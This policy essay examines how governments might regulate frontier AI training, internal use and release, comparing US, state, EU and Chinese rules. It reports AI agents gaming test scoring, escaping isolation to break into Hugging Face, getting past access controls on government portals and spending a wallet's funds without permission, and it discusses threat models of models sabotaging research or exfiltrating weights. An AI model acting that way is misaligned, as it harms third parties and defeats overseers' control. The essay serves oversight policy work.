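China already regulates generative AI according to whether it is offered to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in 2023. As issued, Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. A developer could therefore train a very capable model and keep it for its own use without registering it under these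 measures.

The measures still affect some training. Article 7 requires providers to use lawfully obtained training data, so a company that hopes to offer its model to the public has to think about the rules before release.

Restricting only release suits a government that worries mainly about what the public reads, because the public doesn't see an unreleased model's output. It is a poor fit for hacking ability, because a model can be used for hacking without being released.

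### The case for power over training

The argument from accuracy assumes that little harm happens while the government waits. Let h be the share of a dangerous model's expected harm that would come before release. With the invented rates above, and if the halfway test comes before any of the harm, that test prevents 70% of the total. The release test can prevent only harm that comes after release:

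0.9 × (1 − h)

The two tests prevent equal amounts of harm when h is about 22%. If h is higher, the less accurate test prevents more. People who disagree about when governments should act are therefore often disagreeing about h. A government could also use both tests and require stronger evidence at the earlier one, which would then stop only extreme cases and raise fewer false alarms.

Amodei's argument from ignorance applies mainly to detailed rules written years ahead. If officials can halt a training run after an alarming checkpoint test, Congress doesn't have to foresee the danger when it passes the law. Officials would probably also find it easier to refuse during training than at release, when the developer has paid for the whole run and customers may be waiting.

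In June, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft, whose makers must satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A manufacturer needs the FAA's permission to fly even a prototype, just as a drug company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before it tests a new drug on people. These examples support control over running an unreleased model more directly than control over training, since nobody needs a licence to design an aircraft. But running and training an AI model are hard to separate, because in reinforcement learning the developer trains the model by running it.

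Campaigners for stricter rules have not always asked for a power to stop training. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment (ARI, 2026). They also asked for independent evaluation of AI development, but did not specify that anyone should be able to halt a training run.

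### What each American proposal could stop

OpenAI's proposal, a June 2026 blueprint that Khan reviews line by line, was the weakest. It would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the release.

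Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which offers legislators stronger options. An agency could fine a developer, bar it from releasing more models until it corrected a violation and, in extreme cases, restrict the use of models already released, but none of these remedies would stop training.

The government acted without a new law. The Miami Herald reports that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June, and that two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were unavailable within hours.

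The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, goes further than either company had. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. LegiScan lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with three Republican and two Democratic sponsors.

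This is a narrow power over training. The word "imminent" probably rules out stopping a run because of what the model might be able to do in six months. The bill also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which leaves some doubt about whether the power covers unfinished runs. The 29-day run in the earlier example reaches that figure only as it ends. A court would probably let the Secretary act before then, because the bill counts a company as a frontier developer once it has started to train such a model.

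The bill doesn't require tests at set points during training, either. Licensed evaluators would report on the largest developers at least every six months, so a month-long run could start and finish between two reports. The evaluators would have to file an extra report within seven days of deciding that new abilities had undermined their earlier conclusions, and refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Large developers would also need a current disclosure statement before they could develop a frontier model. The statement would cover only matters such as ownership and contact details.

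Meanwhile, senators were negotiating their own bill. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) added that the Commerce Secretary might be able to ask for proof of reasonable precautions. The negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

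In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill with almost the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) describes the power as covering "release or usage". According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would also prevent other agencies from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. As reported, it would therefore prevent other officials from stopping training without giving the court the power to do so. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause but also gives the Secretary power over development.

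| Proposal (2026) | What the government could stop | Who decides | Grounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI blueprint, June | Nothing | The developer | None |
| Anthropic framework, June | Release, and use of released models | An agency or a court | Listed violations, including significant catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Training, release and internal use | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
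| Senate draft, September | Release | The government, subject to court challenge | Still under negotiation |
| Anthropic draft bill, October | Release or usage | A federal judge | Imminent catastrophic risk |

TechSpot also mentions a far broader proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and sentence developers who break the ban to 20 years in prison.

### Who decides, and what happens when time runs out

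The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue a provisional order before any hearing, based only on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, even without a technical assessment. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To keep the restriction in place beyond that, the Secretary would have to replace it with a final order based on written findings. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not intervene until there was a final order, and could then overturn it only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

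Forty-five days would have been long enough for GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI confirmed the model's Critical ability 25 days after announcing that it could not rule that ability out. But being unable to rule out an ability may not justify a finding of imminent risk. At the earlier price of $2 per chip per hour, a mistaken order that left 100,000 chips idle for 45 days would cost $216 million, more than the whole 29-day run.

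Under Anthropic's October draft, a federal judge in Washington would decide whether to stop a release. According to TechSpot, an evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report a catastrophic risk, and the department would then take the evidence to the judge. Newsquawk (2026), citing Punchbowl, reports that Anthropic had objected to the senators' plan for a stronger department role, which would have given Commerce an ongoing injunction power.

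Requiring the government to go to a judge first better protects developers against arbitrary decisions. It also works reasonably well for a release, which a developer can postpone while the judge considers the case. A training run, however, would continue in the meantime. If the court took two weeks, the 29-day run would be almost half finished by the ruling. A law that used this procedure for training would therefore need to allow a temporary halt that expired unless the court upheld it. Anthropic's June framework lists a similar measure as an option for imminent catastrophic risks.

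The framework also suggests limiting the evidence on which an agency can act. Legislators could require the agency to identify a specific violation, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant danger, rather than rely on its own view of the risk. This is practical at release, when reports are due. During training, the agency would have nothing comparable to act on unless the law also required developers to file checkpoint results.

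The proposals differ most sharply over what happens if the tester runs out of time. Under OpenAI's blueprint, if CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty, which gives the developer a reason to want CAISI to be backlogged. Khan objects that the rule makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. Under the FRONTIER Act, training could resume once a provisional order lapsed, and the Secretary could not issue another on materially the same facts. Under Anthropic's framework, by contrast, releasing a model without giving the evaluator enough time or access would itself be a violation, so the developer has a good reason to hand over the model early.

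### Amodei's change of position

In June, Amodei said the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that posed unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. He did not ask for power over training. But he acknowledged that models might soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need stronger measures.

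Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" safely. His central proposal, quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is that the government should be able to block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk to the public. These decisions should follow a well-defined administrative process, Amodei says. He also proposes a waiting period before companies use new models to improve later ones.

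Amodei's position goes beyond the draft bill his company circulated six weeks earlier. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, but a government could stop one dangerous training run while letting the others continue.

His November principles may also let the government intervene earlier than the FRONTIER Act would. They would require a company to assess the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model, so officials could have an assessment to judge on the first day. A forecast could also show that a planned model presents an unacceptable risk without showing that the danger is imminent. In effect, the government could veto a run before it began, but unlike under a licence, the company would not need permission for every run.

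Such a veto would depend on forecasts of specific abilities, which developers still find difficult to make. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects contested judgement calls under any legal process because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports the veto, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves. But he would rather slow AI development by capping the compute that companies use for AI research, which would require fewer judgements about what a particular model can do.

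## What harm can a model do before it is released?

A power to veto training runs is worth having only if waiting until release would be dangerous. If an unreleased model could hurt nobody, the collapse argument would be correct but unimportant, because even if a capability-based limit came too late to stop the training, the government could still keep the model from the public.

Most product law roughly assumes that a product is not dangerous until people use it. A car maker, for example, can crash-test a new car before selling it without putting the public at risk. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that AI is different, because a company can endanger the public just by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. The argument was largely theoretical in January 2025, but by October 2026 OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of its models misbehaving,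 many of them in training or testing.

### How internal use differs from release

Customers usually get a model with several layers of protection. Filters block dangerous requests, standing instructions tell the model to stay within its task, and in some products a second model reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI tested some of these layers for its technical report on the July break-in at Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product made models less than a hundredth as likely to attack systems outside their task. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

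Staff inside the company often work without these layers. Filters interfere with legitimate research, and testers turn them off to measure a model's full capabilities. Some staff also use the "helpful-only" versions described earlier, which comply with any request.

An internal model may also have much more access than a customer's coding agent, which normally works on the customer's files. A developer's own agent may edit the code that trains later models and start jobs on the company's computing clusters. In a risk report from April 2026, Anthropic analysed how a model might abuse such access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

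Before release, a model has no outside users to notice trouble, though outsiders may still notice harm that reaches them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki as a message board, and that outsiders made this public before OpenAI did. But nobody outside the company would notice if a model quietly spoiled a safety experiment.

### Four routes to harm

A model might act against its instructions. METR's examples include sabotaging AI research, copying its own weights out of the company, and persuading or coercing people into helping it. METR points out that some of this could happen during training, before anyone uses the model.

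An insider might also misuse a model that does exactly what it is told. An employee with a helpful-only version could use it to plan a cyberattack or steal from a rival. The employee would once have needed skilled accomplices, who might have refused or told someone. Testing before release does not prevent this if the employee already has access.

The company's leaders could also misuse a model or gain too much power from it. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, expects developers to use the most advanced future systems internally first. One of its main concerns in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is that a company could build up power that nobody outside can detect or check. Secrecy can be harmful even if the company means well. METR gives the example of a model that makes extremely realistic images of any scene. Whoever has the model can more easily fool people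 who don't know it exists, because they have less reason to be suspicious of shocking pictures.

The fourth route is indirect. A company can use a model to build a stronger one, which may then cause harm in any of these ways. (Thieves are a further danger, since they can steal weights that the company never meant to release.)

### How internal models speed up AI research

Developers increasingly use their models to automate AI research and development, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* observes. A model can write code, run experiments, look for errors in the results and suggest what to try next. How much this speeds up research depends on how much of the work the model can do, because the rest goes no faster than before. If the model speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the overall speed-up is:

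1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Suppose a new generation of models normally takes 12 months to develop, and the current model does 60% of the work five times as fast. Development is then 1.9 times as fast overall, and the next generation takes about 6 months. If that generation can do 80% of the work five times as fast, development becomes 2.8 times as fast as normal, and the following generation takes just over 4 months. These figures are invented, but they show how each model can speed up development of the next even if none is released.

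If a model speeds up only 60% of research work, the other 40% limits the overall speedup to a factor of 2.5, even if the model is infinitely fast. Much of that 40% may be time spent waiting for experiments to finish on a fixed number of chips, so people who expect chips to be the main constraint tend to expect a smaller effect from automation. People who expect models to choose better experiments, and so need fewer of them, expect a larger effect.

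Apollo Research's other main concern is that a company might do this work with a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could pass its faults on to its successors, and researchers who relied on it might not notice.

A rule that applies only to release could make this worse. If a regulator delays a model's release for six months and the developer uses the model throughout to do research 1.9 times as fast, the developer makes almost a year's worth of ordinary progress in that time, while its competitors and the public have no access to the model.

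### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known incident before release was the July 2026 break-in. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

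OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their written reasoning suggests that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could pass tasks they could not complete. They thought the scorer would check whether they had found the answer in the intended way, but it did not, so most of this effort was unnecessary.

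About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but in the test they ran without the filters that customers get. A rule on release would not have applied to the research model, and it would have applied only to the public version of Sol, not the unfiltered version that broke in.

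Many rules on internal use would not have applied either, because the agents were being tested and not doing work for the company. For example, the waiting period that annawang proposes would have allowed the test because it exempts safety testing.

The behaviour also began before the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during a training run, and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. In some training tasks, agents earned rewards for getting round restrictions, which made them more likely to do it again. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased over one of the runs that contributed to the research model. Training had therefore reinforced the behaviour before anyone could have considered releasing or using the model.

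OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test, but the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July.

The outside investigation's agreed scope did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The researchers couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. They had six days at OpenAI to get through about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. The overall numbers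 are probably about right, but the detailed account of what the agents were trying to do is less certain.

### Other cases from 2026

Most of the 19 incidents that OpenAI had published by mid-October happened in May or June, and the company typically discovered or disclosed them months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an internal model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An automated grader still marked some of the model's answers correct. In another, on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet during testing and spent money from it without permission. OpenAI discovered this in September.

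The case that caused the most political trouble involved Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal. The AI Incident Database dates it to 18 June and describes an OpenAI agent that got round repeated blocks while researching public spending on medicines. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. The research could have been a training exercise, a test or somebody's actual work, so it is hard to tell which kind of rule would have applied. A rule on release would have been relevant only if the agent was running a model that the public could use.

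Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests before release. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A rule on release would have applied to Mythos 5 only after the unauthorised access, and might never have applied to the research model because it was internal.

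| Case | Was the model unreleased? | Testing or working use? | Would a rule on release have applied? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes, for about 95% of the agents | Testing | Only to the public version of Sol |
| Hospital bed data | Internal model | Training or testing | No |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Unclear; from the GPT-5.6 Sol family | Testing | Not to the test |
| Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | Only if the public could use the model |
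| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Yes | Testing | Too late for Mythos 5, perhaps never for the other |

### How much the incidents prove

Supporters of release-only rules can fairly point out that none of these cases did much lasting damage. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

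But the damage was limited in large part because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get better test scores. They still gained control of parts of its production systems, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". An agent with the same skills and a more harmful goal could have done much more damage in the nine days between the first successful intrusion and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible.

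Internal testing also lets developers find faults before the public encounters them. OpenAI ran ExploitGym partly to decide what safeguards its models would need at release. After its own incidents, Anthropic searched its records of internal tests on pre-release models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found several badly configured test environments, though none had led a model to compromise outside systems, and that it built a filter to block escape attempts as they happen. If governments banned testing before release, customers would discover such faults instead.

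This is a strong argument for allowing tests, but it does little to justify leaving them unregulated. A government that controls only release needs someone to test each model's hacking ability at full strength, with the filters off. It would therefore be asking for the kind of test that went wrong in July, with no say over how securely the company ran it. Ordinary internal work also doesn't provide the same benefit. METR accepts that testing before release is probably necessary, but wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use.

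The incidents are also relevant to h, the share of a dangerous model's expected harm that comes before release. In the earlier example, a less accurate test during training prevented more harm than a test at release if h was above about 22%. h is zero for misuse by customers, but it could be large for models acting against instructions, since developers run new models first and give them fewer safeguards and more access. If each danger made up half of the expected harm, and half of the harm from models acting against instructions came before release, h would be 25%.

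Nobody can estimate h from a count of incidents, though. OpenAI's list comes largely from its own training and testing, so it is weak evidence of how often customers cause harm. It also leaves out anything the company failed to notice, and companies are most likely to miss insider misuse and quiet sabotage.

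## Can rules on deployment reach a developer's internal use?

A law on deployment covers a developer's internal use only if it counts that use as deployment or has separate provisions for it. California, New York and Illinois chose separate provisions. Their laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company that lets only its own staff use a model has not deployed it, however much they use it.

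These provisions mostly require companies to report on internal use. None of the three laws lets officials stop it because a model is dangerous.

Kwon and Casper examined the main laws and bills as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps in how these treat internal use. One is that it is often unclear whether a rule applies at all, because the same work, such as a model writing code for its successor, can count both as exempt research and as ordinary use.

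Another gap is that companies assess models at fixed times, while internal models keep changing. Staff can manage without the stable version that customers want, so the developer can fine-tune the model every day, connect it to other systems or split it into several variants.

Finally, regulators cannot ask about models they don't know exist. To show that a law applies to a model, a regulator needs to know its training compute, its abilities and its uses. The regulator often cannot demand this information until it has shown that the law applies.

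### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 ties its main public duty to deployment. Under the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. It never has to publish one for a model it keeps internal.

Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. It must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) takes this to mean that the company must explain, before such use begins, what safeguards it has and why it thinks they are adequate.

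The law does not define "extensively", so the word could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A company could let 50 researchers use a model for six months and still describe that use as testing.

If a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. So if a company promises in its framework not to use models above some level of hacking ability for internal work, that promise becomes a capability-based limit backed by a small fine. But the company chose the limit and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

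Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company specifies. The state does not get the test data behind the summary. A company that has made no new assessment seems to have nothing to send.

The duty to report incidents covers internal models too, but few events qualify. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. In September, Governor Newsom asked experts to consider adding loss-of-control incidents like that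 one to the definition of a reportable incident (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in a rewritten form that copies much of California's SB 53, including the undefined word "extensively". The bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), differs from SB 53 in some useful ways. The state has to agree to any reporting schedule other than a quarterly one, and the new oversight office can require further reports by rule. A large developer also may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence, because the statement covers only ownership and contact details and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

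The rewrite also removed a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was in the law as first signed, according to the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance with SB 53, so it has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

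Illinois partly fixes this. Its SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a filing like New York's from January 2027 and a safety framework from January 2028. Large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither of the other states requires this. The auditor can read unredacted documents, and the company cannot make payment depend on the findings. But the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, and does not have to test any model.

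### The European Union

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between "placing on the market" and "putting into service". The second term includes supplying an AI system for the developer's "own use", so Kwon and Casper conclude that using a system internally in the EU can bring it under the Act.

The Act treats a model separately from the system built around it, and its duties for general-purpose models depend on placing the model on the market. But under Recital 97, a model also counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model usually needs tools and permissions to do useful work inside a company, and adding them makes it part of a system. Kwon and Casper therefore think the Act would cover most internal models that do useful work.

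Recital 97 also gives some reason to doubt Kwon and Casper's reading, because it exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which supports their reading for the most capable models. Even so, a recital only guides the interpretation of a law.

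The Act also has two research exemptions, one for systems built and used solely for scientific research and one for research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. Kwon and Casper argue that neither should protect a company that uses a model to speed up its commercial research. The company could reply that building the next model is development in the ordinary sense of the word. Kwon and Casper's view is more convincing for a model that hundreds of engineers rely on than for one that a small team is trying out. An American company could also avoid the question by keeping the model away from its European staff.

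For models within the Act's scope, the Code of Practice goes further than the American laws. Companies that sign it must manage risk throughout a model's life and reassess the model after certain changes in the compute used to train or run it, or in its tools and access. However, the company decides whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier case that the model was safe.

A company must submit the detailed report on a model's capabilities only when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's procedures for an internal model. That expectation is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should also be due.

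### The Risk Evaluation Act

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create broad powers to demand information but defines deployment narrowly. Companies developing advanced models for interstate or foreign commerce would have to join a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights when the Department of Energy asked.

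But the bill defines deployment as giving someone access outside the developer's custody, and prohibits only deployment without compliance. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could use a powerful internal model for years without taking part. Officials would probably find out only if an employee told them or the company eventually released the model.

### A model that changes every day

Suppose it is 2028, when all three state laws will be fully in force. A large developer has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It tests the model on 10 January, and the results are reassuring. Several hundred engineers in California, New York, Chicago and Paris start using the model for their work, and every night the developer fine-tunes it on company code. In February the developer lets the model start training runs and edit the code that trains its successor. By 10 March nobody outside the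 company has used the model, and the company has no plans to release it.

If each of the 60 nightly updates makes the model 0.5% better on some measure of ability, the total improvement is:

1.005^60 − 1 = 35%

No single update looks important, so a company that compares each version only with the previous one may never decide that the model has changed materially. The new permissions also matter, but none of the state laws requires a new assessment because of them.

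| Law | January | February | March and later | Can officials stop internal use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | The review that the company's framework describes | Nothing, unless the framework promises it | Summary of January's assessment, perhaps at the end of March | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, plus a current disclosure statement | Nothing, unless the framework promises it | The same summary | No; small fines for a missing statement |
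| Illinois SB 315 | The same as New York | Nothing, unless the framework promises it | The same summary, and an audit once a year | No; small fines for a missing statement |
| EU Act and Code, if they apply | Notice to the Commission, evaluation and risk reduction | Reassessment if the new tools or access cross a trigger | Updated report if the company finds a material change | Perhaps, through an order to reduce risk |
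| Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Code, data and weights, if officials ask | The same | The same | No |

California's officials would therefore learn at the end of March what the model was like in January. Kwon and Casper, who use the same timeline in their own example, suggest that the company's criteria for a "substantially modified" model might require an earlier disclosure. But the text of SB 53 is weaker, because it ties those criteria to the public transparency report, which is due only on deployment. If the company never releases the model, even a complete overhaul in February would not trigger a disclosure under those criteria.

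The Illinois auditor, who might arrive in November, could report that the company had skipped a new assessment if its framework promised one whenever a model gained important permissions. Without that promise, the company would have complied.

### When to test again

Developers can fairly object that repeated testing would interfere with research. If each round of tests takes five days, retesting after all 60 updates would take 300 days.

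A better rule would compare each version with the last one the company fully tested. If a 10% improvement triggered retesting, the model in the example would need it after updates 20, 40 and 60, or three times in two months. The company would need to estimate the improvement between full tests, but quick automated tests might be good enough for that. Lorica, who is generally wary of new AI regulation, calls short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise.

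The law could also base the trigger on what the model does or can access. Kwon and Casper suggest asking whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model has access to sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. This avoids arguments about whether the work is research, but regulators would mostly have to rely on the company's own answers.

A limit on the compute used to run the model would be easier to check. Suppose the company had to carry out a review once a model had used 10^24 operations for internal work. A model with 200 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10^11 operations for each token. If staff used it to produce 100 billion tokens a day, it would reach the limit in 25 days. But a single agent producing 10 million tokens a day would take almost 700 years to reach it, even if the agent had permission to rewrite the company's training code.

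The share of work that AI does is also a poor guide. Kwon and Casper cite Amodei's 2025 statement that AI generated about 90% of the code inside Anthropic. A threshold of 10% or even 50% would probably cover every model that a leading developer uses seriously. It would at least define "extensive" use, but it would not identify the riskiest uses.

New access is probably the best trigger for retesting a model. A company has to give a model permission before the model can start training runs, and it can log each permission for an auditor to check. In the example, the company would have had to test the model again in February before giving it the new permissions.

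### Registers, evaluators and whistleblowers

New York and Illinois will have lists of large developers, but not of the models those developers use. A confidential register could record each important internal model, its latest test results and its permissions, so that officials would know what to ask about. New York's oversight office might be able to create such a register without a new law, under its power to require further reports. It would have to decide when a variant of a model needs its own entry, because a developer can turn one tested model into dozens of variants.

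A register would still contain only what companies chose to report, which is one reason to place evaluators inside the companies. Kwon and Casper compare this to nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. Lorica reports that Anthropic has given researchers from METR access similar to an employee's. In the example, an evaluator with such access could have noticed the new permissions in February instead of reading about the January tests in March.

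California is considering a requirement of this kind. Newsom's September order asked experts to consider requiring frontier companies to host an independent verification organisation in their labs. A week earlier, he signed laws creating a framework for such organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports.

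The evaluators' independence would depend partly on who paid them. Lorica cites credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the financial crisis, they took money from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top grades to many bad mortgage securities. Illinois forbids auditors and developers from holding financial interests in each other, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. A state could instead assign the evaluators and bill the developers. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers the cost of administering their laws.

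Companies also worry that an evaluator or a register could expose trade secrets through a leak, a security breach or a public-records request. The state laws exempt reports on internal use from public-records rules. Illinois also lets companies restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to read sensitive material on the premises. Kwon and Casper add that banks, nuclear operators and drug companies already share confidential information with regulators.

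The security worry is harder to dismiss, because each outsider with access to a model adds a way for it to be stolen, and a foreign intelligence service could use a register to find the models worth stealing. These risks are a good reason to keep the weights and the most sensitive records at the company and have evaluators work there. They are a weaker reason to have no evaluators, since companies under competitive pressure are already tempted to skimp on security, and an evaluator could check for that too.

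Employees may be the only reliable source if a company hides a violation. But the special protections in California and Illinois cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility under SB 53. An engineer who connected the model to the training system in February would probably not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect reports of violations. New York's law included employee safeguards when the governor first signed it, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, but the rewritten text has none.

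Better whistleblower protection would not help much in the example, because the company may not have broken any rule. An employee could still report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, but would need reasonable grounds for believing the danger exists, which would be hard to find without new tests.

### A power to stop internal use

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, argues that SB 53 is right to start with reporting. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. It lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, while public bodies check what the companies tell them.

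SB 53 is weak on checking internal use, since California's officials receive summaries and have no power under the law to inspect the model. The Carnegie report accepts that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. It also treats the level of detail in safety frameworks as one of the main choices in putting the law into practice. A framework that stated exactly when internal use becomes extensive, and when the company would test again, would give the attorney general something definite to enforce.

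Eight days after the report came out, California's government published recommendations that go much further. They include independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and a power to cap AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would have to enact them. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend internal use only if there were an imminent catastrophic risk.

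An emergency power would suit an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, if officials learned of it in time. It would be of little use in the March example, where nobody has evidence of an emergency but the model has changed a great deal since anyone last tested it properly. A regulator could instead issue a more limited order, requiring the company to withdraw the model's new permissions until it had tested the current version. The engineers could keep using the model for everything they had used it for in January.

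## What can be done about dangerous weights that already exist?

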